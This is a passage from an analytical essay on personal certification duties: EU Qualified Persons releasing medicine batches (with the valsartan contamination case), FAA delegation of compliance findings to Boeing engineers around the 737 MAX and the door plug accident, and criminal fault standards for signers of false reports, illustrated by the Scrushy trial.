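In paragraph 1.6 of the annex, the European Commission requires the QP to do only three tasks personally. She must ensure that the manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that the company has met any extra requirements of national law, and that the certification is entered in the register. None of these tasks requires her to look at the medicine or its test results.

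The main requirements are the 21 further points in paragraph 1.7. The QP is responsible for ensuring that all of them are met, but trained staff or outside firms may do the work. Several concern materials and suppliers: the source of every ingredient, the audits of the factories, and the manufacture of the active substance under GMP. Others concern the batch itself, such as whether its records are complete, its test results meet the specification and investigations have gone far enough. A third group, on matters beyond the batch, requires the QP to know that earlier batches are still stable on the shelf, that no current complaint or recall casts doubt on this one, and that someone has evaluated the effect of any change to the manufacturing process.

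No one could do all of this alone for each batch, and the European Commission accepts that the QP has to rely on the company's quality system, provided she has "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". The annex doesn't define the phrase, but its other provisions suggest what it involves. She needs detailed knowledge of the steps she takes responsibility for, and should be able to prove that her training is up to date. If she relies on an outside firm's audit of a supplier, she should ensure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing, and have access to the documents behind it. She should know the outcome of any audit with a critical bearing on quality before she certifies. The audits have to be repeated at intervals that depend on the risk.

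In practice, she spends much of her effort deciding whom and what to trust. For example, the Italian batch record gives a drying temperature, but she did not see the thermometer. Her reliance on that number is well founded if the factory calibrates its thermometers, an auditor has checked that it does, and earlier records contain the small irregularities of real measurements. It is poorly founded if the last audit was six years ago, or if she has noticed that every batch is recorded at exactly 60.0 degrees and has not asked why. Software produces a growing share of such records, and a draft Annex 22 to the same guide would set rules for AI models in drug manufacturing.

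This standard is stricter than the executives' "based on my knowledge" wording. It is closer to the section 302 clause on controls, but the QP has to be satisfied with her system each time she signs, whereas the executives evaluate a company-wide system once a quarter. She also has the training to examine the system herself.

### Several QPs, one batch

The certifying QP may take responsibility for every stage of manufacture or share it with the QPs who confirmed particular steps. If they share it, the European Commission requires all parties to formally agree on a document that specifies who assesses the effect of any deviation. A QP who signs a confirmation takes responsibility for what she confirms.

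The Italian QP in the example has the same legal status as her Belgian colleague, meets the same training requirements, and faces discipline from her own national authority. When responsibility moves down this chain, it therefore reaches another expert who is answerable for it. Sub-certifications given to a chief financial officer differ from a QP's confirmation because section 302 does not cover the people who sign them.

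A requirement can still be missed between the two QPs. A site that performs only part of the work may confirm only that it followed GMP and its written agreement. Its QP need not have seen the marketing authorisation unless the agreement makes her responsible for compliance with it. Suppose the marketing authorisation requires the tablets to cool for an hour before packing, but the agreement omits this step. The Italian QP can truthfully confirm that her site met the agreement, and the Belgian QP can rely on her in good faith. The Grenfell fire strategy failed in much the same way. The European Commission tries to prevent such gaps by making the certifying QP ensure that all necessary steps have been completed, however many sites took part, so comparing the agreement with the marketing authorisation is part of that QP's job.

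A QP is responsible for whether a batch matches the medicine's licence. The marketing authorisation holder, the company that owns the licence, has "ultimate responsibility" for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime, including whether the licence describes a good medicine.

### Certifying a batch that went wrong

Destroying every batch affected by a manufacturing mishap would waste medicine and could cause shortages. The European Commission lets a QP certify a batch despite an unexpected departure from GMP or from the process in the marketing authorisation, provided that the active substance, other ingredients, packaging and finished medicine still meet their registered specifications. The company must investigate thoroughly and correct the root cause, and a risk assessment must conclude that the effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. The company must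 also consider whether to add the batch to the programme that tests how medicines age.

If the Italian dryer runs three degrees too hot for twenty minutes because a sensor failed, the QP may be able to certify the tablets once the factory has replaced the sensor and shown that the heat did no harm. If the tablets dissolve too slowly to meet the specification, she can't certify them under this rule. If the dryer overheats every week, the deviation is no longer unexpected, and the company has to repair the process or apply to change its licence. The annex also warns that for vaccines and other biological medicines, any departure from the approved process can have unexpected effects.

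Deciding whether a deviation's effect is negligible is the part of the job that depends most on judgement, and probably where commercial pressure is greatest. "Negligible" has no numerical definition. The batch may be worth a lot of money, a hospital may be waiting for it, and the people who write the risk assessment often work for the department that made the mistake. The certificate's prescribed contents include no line for exceptions, so a batch with a well-handled deviation leaves the plant with the same "full compliance" statement as a batch with none. A pharmacist can't tell the two apart, though an inspector can by checking the company's records.

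### Discipline and dependence on the employer

National authorities, not the EU, discipline QPs. Article 52 requires each member state to ensure that QPs fulfil their duties, either through administrative measures or by subjecting them to a professional code of conduct. A member state may also provide for a QP to be suspended as soon as proceedings against her begin. Since she cannot certify while suspended, she can lose her livelihood before the case is decided. The Council of the European Union text extends a suspension to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, which matters most for contractors who certify for several companies.

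If the QP does not perform her duties, authorities may also act against the company by suspending production or withdrawing its manufacturing authorisation. This gives the company a strong reason to want her to do the job properly.

Whether a QP can go to prison depends on national criminal law. The Council of the European Union text requires member states to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Its non-exhaustive list of subjects that the penalties must cover includes falsified medicines and advertising, but not improper certification of a batch. A more general offence might still apply. Under Germany's Medicines Act, for example, anyone who puts an unsafe medicine on the market faces up to three years in prison, or up to one year if merely negligent. The law does threaten a QP's career, but it is hard to say how serious that threat is in practice. No EU-wide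 register records how often authorities suspend or prosecute QPs, so nobody can work out an enforcement rate like the one the Steinbergs calculated for the SEC.

The QP's independence is the weaker side of the arrangement. She certifies the products of the company that pays her. The law describes her as being at the company's disposal, and the directive itself contains no rule against dismissing a QP who refuses to certify. The duty to report an unexpected replacement helps, because an inspector can ask why she left, but it applies only after she has gone. A separate 2019 EU directive prohibits retaliation against workers who report breaches of medicines law, but a QP who says only that she is not yet satisfied with an investigation may not have reported a breach.

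If one QP refuses to certify a batch, a company with several QPs can quietly ask another. The annex does not require the second QP to find out whether a colleague has already refused the batch, although she would be responsible for it if she certified it. An owner who serves as the company's QP is not independent of the company in the first place.

Still, the QP has advantages that few employees enjoy. She keeps her qualification if she moves to another company, and the suspension rule gives her a self-interested reason to resist pressure, which she can state openly. The company can't operate without a QP, so a public quarrel with one is expensive. EU law has chosen knowledge over independence, the two qualities Thompson identifies in an overseer. It tries to make up for some of the lost independence with a personal duty, a scarce qualification and a legal bar on selling without her.

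### Valsartan: batches that met the specification

The Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical made valsartan, the active substance in many tablets for high blood pressure and heart failure. In June 2018 a customer complained about an unidentified peak in a test for leftover solvents, according to a warning letter the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Huahai that November. The impurity was N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans. In July 2018, authorities in Europe and the United States began recalling tablets made with Huahai's valsartan.

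The contamination went back to 2012, when Huahai changed its manufacturing process. The new process used the solvent dimethylformamide, which can break down into dimethylamine, and sodium nitrite, which destroyed a leftover reagent. Under acidic conditions, the nitrite reacts with dimethylamine to form NDMA. Routine tests did not detect the NDMA because laboratories test for the impurities that chemists expect from a process, and the European Medicines Agency called this one unexpected.

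The amounts were small by ordinary standards and large for a substance of this kind. The agency's early estimate used an average of 60 parts per million in Huahai's valsartan. At the highest daily dose, 320 milligrams, that comes to

320 mg × 60 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0192 mg, or about 19 micrograms of NDMA a day.

European regulators later adopted a limit of 96 nanograms a day, about 200 times less. The agency estimated that if 100,000 people took the affected tablets at the highest dose every day for six years, there could be 22 extra cases of cancer over their lifetimes.

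For about six years, QPs in Europe certified batches that contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. They had the power to stop every batch but no sign that they should, because the test results met the specifications and the specifications did not cover NDMA. Reading each file more carefully would not have changed which tablets they released.

The manufacturing was at fault as well as the standard. GMP requires a manufacturer to evaluate the possible effects of a process change, and the FDA's letter criticised Huahai for failing to assess its change adequately. If the letter is right, not every stage of manufacture was "in full compliance" with GMP, and the certificates were wrong to say so. The 21 points in the annex include an evaluation of the impact of any change, so a demanding QP could have asked for Huahai's. But she would have been in Europe, reading a supplier's account of its own chemistry,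 usually through an audit by someone else, and she would have needed to think of a reaction that the regulators had also missed. Her reliance was probably well founded by any test that an inspector would have applied in 2017.

The United States is a rough comparison, because its rules give the power to approve or reject a batch to a company's quality control unit and do not require a named expert with qualifications set by law. Huahai's valsartan reached American patients too, so the QP's signature made no visible difference to this failure. That is little evidence of how well QPs catch mislabelled, weak or badly stored batches, which they are well placed to detect. The public rarely hears about those successes because a batch held in quarantine does not harm patients.

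European regulators responded by changing the standards. In 2019 they set limits for nitrosamines in valsartan and related drugs, told the manufacturers to review their processes, and then asked companies to check other medicines for the same risk. The European Medicines Agency's lessons-learnt report on the sartan drugs, published in June 2020, recommended changes to the guidance on impurities and on GMP, and greater clarity about the responsibilities of the companies involved in making a medicine. A QP who certifies valsartan today can check it against the nitrosamine limits, but she would have no more reason to stop tablets containing another harmful impurity that no chemist has predicted than QPs had in 2012.

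## Approving on the regulator's behalf: delegated sign-off in aviation

A Qualified Person signs as the company's expert, and government inspectors check her work later. In US aviation, a company's engineer can sign in the government's place. When an authorised Boeing engineer finds that part of an aircraft meets the safety rules, her finding counts as the Federal Aviation Administration's own, and FAA engineers often don't repeat the work.

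The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) describes three main kinds of certificate that the FAA issues. A *type certificate* approves a design. A *production certificate* allows a manufacturer to build aircraft to that design. An *airworthiness certificate* confirms that a single finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA has delegated authority to Boeing for work on all three.

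Issuing an airworthiness certificate resembles certifying a batch of tablets, because the signer checks a finished product against an approved description. Type certification goes further, because the engineers who make the findings help decide whether the design should be approved, while a QP takes the medicine's licence as given.

### From appointed engineers to authorised companies

The US government has relied on private individuals to examine and test aircraft since at least 1927, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the present system. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began appointing *designated engineering representatives*, engineers who could approve technical data on its behalf. Many worked for manufacturers, but each held the authority personally, and the government chose and supervised them.

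From the 1950s the government also delegated work to whole organisations, such as makers of small aircraft and repair stations, under separate programmes. The 2005 rule replaced these with a single programme, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA needed the help because its certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years, according to a 1993 report by Congress's auditors. The FAA also said the organisations' approvals were as good as its own, though it was judging a policy it wanted to expand.

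Under an ODA, the company holds the authority, and a group of at least two people within it, called the ODA unit, carries out the delegated work. The company selected the unit's members, and the FAA concentrated on overseeing the company's system rather than each engineer. The FAA expected many individual designees at large companies to give up their personal status and join a unit. Of the 36 organisations and people who commented on the proposal, 14 opposed it, including the air traffic controllers' union, which also represents FAA engineers.

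The 2005 rule describes people who perform delegated work as "legally distinct from" their employer and requires them to act independently of it. The FAA can withdraw the delegation at any time and for any reason. But the company pays the unit member's salary, and she may return to its design work as soon as she has signed. The FAA insisted that the programme did not introduce "any type of selfcertification". That is legally correct, since the finding belongs to the FAA, but it is true in practice only if she can refuse her employer as freely as an FAA engineer could.

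Boeing received its first ODA in 2009. By 2024 its unit had more than 1,000 people, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, written by a panel that Congress had ordered. The FAA's Seattle certification office, which mainly oversees Boeing's airliners, had about 40 employees in 2021. The FAA would need to hire far more people to take back all of this work.

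### One finding, from test data to signature

Suppose Boeing wants to install a new passenger seat. A federal rule requires the seat to protect its occupant in a survivable crash. In one test, a laboratory straps a dummy into the seat and subjects it to a deceleration of at least 16 times the force of gravity. If the dummy's head can strike something, such as the seat in front, a head injury score calculated from the head's acceleration must not exceed 1,000.

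Boeing begins with a certification plan, which lists the rules that apply, how Boeing will show that it meets each one (a test, a calculation or an inspection) and who will decide whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA chooses which of these decisions to keep. It would probably delegate the decision on a familiar seat design.

Before the test, one unit member approves the test plan and another checks that the seat on the sled matches the drawings, because a good result from a stronger seat would not show that the one Boeing intends to install complies. The laboratory runs the test, perhaps with a unit member watching, and the dummy's instruments give a score of 720. Boeing's engineers then write a report arguing that the seat complies. The FAA calls this the *showing* of compliance, and it is the company's job.

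The FAA is responsible for the *finding* of compliance, and a unit member makes it on the FAA's behalf. She reads the report and asks, for instance, whether the laboratory calibrated its instruments and tested the most dangerous seating position. If she is satisfied, she signs a statement listing the documents she examined and the paragraphs of the rules that they satisfy. Otherwise, she sends the report back. Once she signs, Boeing can count that requirement as met.

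Only the FAA can decide which version of the rules applies to a modified aircraft, write special conditions for features the rules did not anticipate, grant exemptions and issue the type certificate. It can also reopen and reverse a unit member's decision. The FAA argues that delegating routine findings frees its own engineers to examine whatever is new or critical to safety.

The seat is easy to check because there is a number to compare with a limit. A *system safety assessment* is much harder to check because its writers must ask how a system could fail, how often each failure is likely to occur and how serious the result would be. The answer may depend on how quickly a surprised pilot reacts. A unit member who approves such an assessment also relies on other engineers' description of the system. If they change the design without telling her, she has approved a system that the company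 is no longer building.

### What unit members and the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat farther forward, which affected how the nose pitched up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle of the oncoming air. False readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

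The fullest account of what Boeing's unit members knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from company emails and interviews. In June 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and the unit member they consulted agreed.

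The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing had also given the FAA some documents that presented MCAS as new. Boeing pointed out that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. Even so, someone whose job was to act for the FAA had approved a plan to draw less FAA attention.

Other emails show that people at Boeing came close to identifying the flaw. In December 2015 a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single sensor. In June 2016 a colleague with the title of adviser asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and another employee replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not shut down in either accident. A unit member could have refused to approve the system until someone demonstrated the shutdown, but an engineer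 has little reason to doubt a confident answer from the team that built the system.

Boeing also kept test evidence from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's internal document gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The company updated that document six times between 2015 and 2018 without telling the FAA about the slow response, because no rule specifically required it to.

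The FAA's knowledge was scattered among its offices. At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, two leaders of the MAX programme approved a redesign that allowed MCAS to activate at lower speeds. At 11:16 the same morning, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, emailed an official in the FAA office that deals with pilot training to ask permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Forkner knew about the redesign. It found that one of the two leaders, the chief project engineer, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

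That September, the FAA delegated to Boeing the certification of the flight control computer, including the logic that ran MCAS. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes to the aircraft, and Boeing's list did not include MCAS (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA's first full explanation of how MCAS worked came in January 2019, almost two years after it certified the aircraft and three months after the first crash.

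The FAA justifies delegation on the assumption that it can distinguish new and dangerous features from routine ones. With MCAS, it depended on Boeing for the information it needed to do this. Boeing had a commercial reason to present the system as routine, since airlines wanted an aircraft their pilots could fly without simulator training.

DOT OIG, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The danger had already come up inside Boeing, whose engineers had asked about the faulty sensor and whose test pilot had experienced the failure. In the valsartan case, by contrast, no one in the supply chain is known to have recognised the impurity for years.

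Keeping the decision inside the FAA would not have guaranteed a better one. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's own specialists estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours. Its limit was one death per 10 million hours, so the estimate was

2.68 ÷ 0.1 = 26.8 times the limit.

The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a new emergency procedure. It calculated that this would contain the risk until July 2019, by which time Boeing would have new software, but the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March of that year.

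### Pressure on the people who sign

In November 2016, while certification of the MAX was at its busiest, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure, which the FAA had already found evidence of. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, more than 520 people took part, and 39 per cent of those who answered believed they had experienced such pressure. Of that group, 80 per cent had experienced it in more than one situation. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on a separate audit by the inspector general, also gives a figure of almost 40 per cent, and adds that 25 per cent had felt pressure from outside their direct line of management.

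The survey measured perceptions, and none of these figures shows that a unit member signed a false finding. Some of the pressure may have been ordinary impatience about a deadline. But the unit members who gave in most completely may have been the least likely to call it undue pressure.

Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised to Congress that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood how to report pressure. However, one of seven internal audits that Boeing carried out in 2018 and 2019 found that unit members lacked confidence that a report would lead to a satisfactory result or protect them. Boeing found no breach of the FAA's rules on pressure in any of the audits.

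The respondents said the pressure came from heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their two roles. The dual role is the hardest of these to fix. DOT OIG found in 2021 that Boeing's structure did not ensure that unit members were adequately independent. An engineer could work on a design for Boeing and then approve the same design for the FAA. The inspector general recommended that the FAA find out how many unit members did both kinds of work and revise its guidance accordingly. An engineer in that position can be biased without any threat from a manager, because she has already convinced herself that the design is sound and rejecting it would mean admitting her own mistake.

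The FAA has penalised Boeing over pressure on its unit members. In November 2018 the agency began a formal action that cited five cases. HSToday reported that in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure or interference. The settlement did not require any manager to pay.

### Who answered for the 737 MAX

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to postpone the prosecution and drop it if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to the airlines that had bought the aircraft, and $500 million to a fund for the victims' families.

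The case took almost five more years to end. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas who had the case, rejected the terms of the plea that December. In 2025 the government negotiated a new agreement not to prosecute, and O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, so Boeing paid large sums but was not convicted. O'Connor wrote that he did not think the dismissal served the public interest but that he had no power to refuse it.

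Forkner was the only individual whom US prosecutors charged over the MAX. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021 on charges of deceiving the FAA about MCAS while it was deciding how much training pilots needed. O'Connor dismissed two of the six counts before trial. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth took less than two hours to acquit him of the four remaining wire fraud counts. His lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign.

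Forkner was charged over what he had told the FAA about the aircraft, not over a finding of compliance, and no unit member was tried for signing one. The people who approved parts of MCAS on the FAA's behalf had signed their approvals, but a signature on an incomplete description is weak evidence of a crime.

Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, lost his job in December 2019. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety after the crashes, without admitting or denying them. He paid no personal penalty under aviation safety law.

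### The 2020 reform and the ban on interference

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The Act kept delegation, as an expert committee had advised the Secretary of Transportation, but gave the FAA more control over the people who sign. Since January 2022, the company has nominated unit members and the FAA has had to approve or reject each one, normally within 30 days. The FAA must also assign its own specialists to advise the units at large manufacturers, and neither the company nor FAA managers may stop them from talking directly to unit members. This restores part of the personal link to the FAA that designated engineering representatives had before 2005.

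Other provisions address the failures over MCAS. Companies must disclose safety-critical information about a design, including what its automated systems do and how they can fail, and the FAA can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. The FAA may not delegate a system safety assessment until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Under these rules, a Boeing engineer in 2015 would have had a legal reason to report the test pilot's slow reaction.

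Section 44742 of Title 49 of the US Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), defines interference in two ways. The first is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to influence a unit member's work improperly. The second is the presence of other duties that conflict with that work. A manager who shouts at a unit member until she signs falls under the first definition. The second may cover a manager who gives her a design to finish by Friday and then expects her to judge it impartially on the FAA's behalf.

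Only a supervisor at a company that makes large aircraft and holds an ODA can commit this offence, so it does not cover customers or colleagues without supervisory duties. The penalty is a civil fine for each violation. Section 44742 refers to another part of the same title for the amount, where the basic maximum for an individual is $1,100. A neighbouring paragraph allows $10,000 for many safety violations, and the government adjusts both figures for inflation. Either fine would be minor for a senior manager trying to deliver an aircraft, and both are far below the $1 million that a company can face for withholding information.

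A unit member must promptly report interference to an office inside her own company, which investigates and sends the report and its results to the FAA. This lets the company correct a problem quickly, but it also makes the company the first to judge a complaint about one of its own managers. The FAA's advisers now give the unit member someone else to talk to.

Proving that a manager pressured an engineer will probably be a bigger problem than the size of the fine. Few managers make threats in writing, and a poor pay rise or a dull new assignment can be an effective punishment but always has an innocent explanation.

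### What the expert panel found at Boeing

The same Act required an expert panel to examine Boeing's unit, and the panel reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. By then Boeing had moved the management of unit members away from the business units that design and sell aircraft. The panel concluded that this gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still do so through salaries and the rankings that determine whom the company lays off first. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers' behaviour changed and they received new assignments they had not asked for.

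Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so the reorganisation had not fully taken effect. Boeing audits each engineering unit member every year on how well she performs her work for the FAA, and the supervisor who decides her pay took part in that audit. If she had just rejected a test report from his team, he would then help assess whether she exercises her authority well.

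Some of the pressure came from the FAA itself. FAA employees described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member's independence from the company is of limited use if the FAA, which she represents, does not support her decisions. In its response, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

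### The European alternative

The European Union avoids the double status by not asking company engineers to act for the regulator. A company that designs large aircraft needs a *design organisation approval* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which examines the company's system for making sure that its designs comply. Within that system, engineers who did not produce a document must check it and sign that it demonstrates compliance, and the head of the design organisation signs a declaration for the whole design. All of them sign for the company. EASA decides how much of the evidence to examine itself, according to the risk and novelty involved, and issues the type certificate. This makes it clearer whom each signatory represents and ensures that a second person checks each document. But the checkers are still employees who face the same pressures over pay and deadlines,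 and EASA also depends on the company to describe its design honestly. EASA had also accepted the 737 MAX, relying largely on the FAA's work.

### The door plug: work that left nothing to sign

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 shortly after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The panel, a *door plug*, filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September so that a supplier's staff could repair rivets, and someone had closed it without putting the bolts back.

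Boeing's procedures required a record whenever workers removed or opened such a part, and that record would have prompted an inspection of the finished job. Nobody created the record, so the inspectors had nothing to sign or refuse to sign, and the investigators could not establish who had closed the plug. A signing duty covers only recorded tasks, so it is least useful where people do work informally to keep a production line moving.

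The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the FAA itself issued the certificate for this aircraft. By then, interior panels covered the door plug, and a government inspector was no more able than a Boeing employee to notice that bolts were missing behind them.

The accident drew attention to how the FAA oversaw the factory. The full title of DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) describes those processes as "not effective". The FAA also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. It has since raised the cap in steps, to 47 a month by the summer of 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

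### Boeing regains its certificates

In 2022 the FAA also withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 787, because of production defects. Boeing kept its ODA for other work throughout. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the ODA for three years from 1 June. On 29 September it began a trial in which Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). In February 2026 the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, still thought more work was needed before Boeing could issue all the certificates itself, according to Bloomberg (2026).

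The trial ended that summer, and since 20 July 2026 Boeing has been able to issue the airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) explained that over eight months it had seen comparable findings about production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. It plans to use its inspectors' time earlier in manufacturing. This makes sense after the door plug accident, because an inspector on the factory floor can see the bolts before anyone covers them.

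Having Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors sign in alternating weeks tested delegated signing better than most regulators ever do. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they should have reported fewer defects than the FAA's inspectors on similar aircraft. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large a difference the trial could have detected. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors and that the company's authority depended on the result. They may behave differently when deliveries are late and nobody is making the comparison.

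The trial also tested only the final check on finished aircraft, so it provided no evidence about findings on new designs, the stage at which the flaws in MCAS were missed. The FAA has kept more of that work itself. It certified the 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft, on 3 August 2026, after a process lasting almost a decade. The FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the system safety assessments and the assumptions about human behaviour.

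## What the signer must have known: fault and reliance

Mark Forkner's defence was that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign of MCAS. Most people who sign a false report can offer a similar defence, because they depend on others for their facts. Whether it works depends on the *fault standard*, the state of mind or lack of care that a prosecutor or regulator must prove to punish the signer.

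### One false report under six standards

Suppose a company makes batteries for electric bicycles. Its engineers overcharge 50 batteries, as the test plan requires, and one catches fire. The test manager, worried about the launch date, deletes that result. The vice-president for engineering then signs a safety report stating that the engineers tested 49 batteries and all of them passed. Her legal position depends on what she knew, although the report is false and cyclists are in the same danger either way.

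| Fault standard | What the prosecutor must prove | A version of the case that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wilfulness | She knew that the report was false and that signing it was illegal | She ordered the deletion after a company lawyer warned her that false safety reports are a crime |
| Knowledge | She knew that the report was false | She had watched a video of the fire, but had no idea that any law applied to the report |
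| Deliberate ignorance | She thought the report was very probably false and took steps to avoid finding out | The manager began to tell her about "a problem with battery 31", and she told him to come back after she had signed |
| Recklessness | She was aware of a serious and unjustified risk that it was false | She noticed the number 49, suspected that someone had dropped a failure, and signed because the launch was on Monday |
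| Negligence | A reasonably careful officer would have found the problem | She had the test plan on her desk and did not compare it with the report |
| Strict liability | She signed, and the report was false | The manager had also altered the plan and the test log, so no ordinary check would have revealed the fire |

Courts and legislators use these words loosely. In US tax cases, an offender acts wilfully if she knew of the legal duty she broke, while under some other statutes "wilfully" means little more than "on purpose". US courts generally treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must both believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A vice-president who sees the number 49, has a bad feeling and signs without asking has taken no such step. She is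 reckless, so a statute that requires knowledge does not cover her.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses several of these standards. Criminal liability for a false certificate requires knowledge, while the Steinbergs read the SEC's civil rule as covering negligence too. The duty to repay bonuses after a restatement is close to strict liability. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that a chief executive and chief financial officer can owe the money even if other people committed all the misconduct.

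A knowledge standard protects honest signers, but it also gives every signer a reason to learn less. Each question the vice-president asks about the tests might turn up a fact that would make it a crime for her to sign. Partly for this reason, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003) argued that Congress should make reckless certification a crime, and that this would make company reports more accurate and cheaper to produce. Congress has not done so. The change would cover a vice-president who notices the number 49 and signs anyway, but not one who never opens the test plan, because she is not aware of any particular risk. A drawback is that a risk tends to look obvious after a battery has burned down somebody's flat, so a jury might wrongly decide that the signer must have been aware of it.

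### Knowledge on trial: Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth ran the largest chain of rehabilitation hospitals in the United States. *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005) summarises the accusations that the company had inflated its profits by at least $1.4 billion since 1999 and that its executives had reportedly deceived the auditor with false ledgers.

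Fifteen former HealthSouth executives pleaded guilty. Five of them had been chief financial officers and testified against Richard Scrushy, the company's founder and chief executive, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. There was little doubt that the accounts were false, so the main question at trial was whether Scrushy had known. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had inflated the figures to profit from the share price, then blamed him to save themselves. Scrushy did not testify. The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005) reports that a juror fell ill after about a month of deliberations, and the jury had to start again with a replacement. Six days later, on 28 June 2005, the jury acquitted him on all 36 charges.

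The jurors said in a statement that the case lacked substantial evidence and that the prosecution's witnesses were not credible, according to American Medical News (2005). This problem will recur wherever the law requires proof of knowledge, because the people best placed to say what a chief executive knew are the ones who told him. They have often taken part in the fraud and agreed to testify in return for a lighter sentence.

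Legal experts interviewed for *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) put more weight on the trial's location. Scrushy was a well-known local philanthropist with a Christian television programme, and John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thought a jury in a neutral city would have convicted him quickly. Only one of the 36 counts concerned certification. Jurors who were not convinced that he had joined in the fraud could hardly find that he had knowingly certified false financial reports, so the verdict is weak evidence about section 906.

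Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom had offered much the same defence in New York a few months earlier, and the jury convicted him. The judge had told the jurors they could treat conscious avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

Scrushy did less well in the civil cases. In 2007 he settled the SEC's fraud claims for $81 million, and in 2009 an Alabama judge held him liable for $2.88 billion in a suit on behalf of the company (JURIST, *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion*, 2009). A civil claim need only be shown to be more likely true than not, while a criminal charge must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, so the standard of proof can matter as much as what the signer must have known.

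### Punishing officers who did not know

US food and drug law allows an executive to be convicted without proof that he knew of the violation. Under the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, he can be guilty of a misdemeanour if his company ships contaminated food or a mislabelled drug and he had the responsibility and authority to prevent it.

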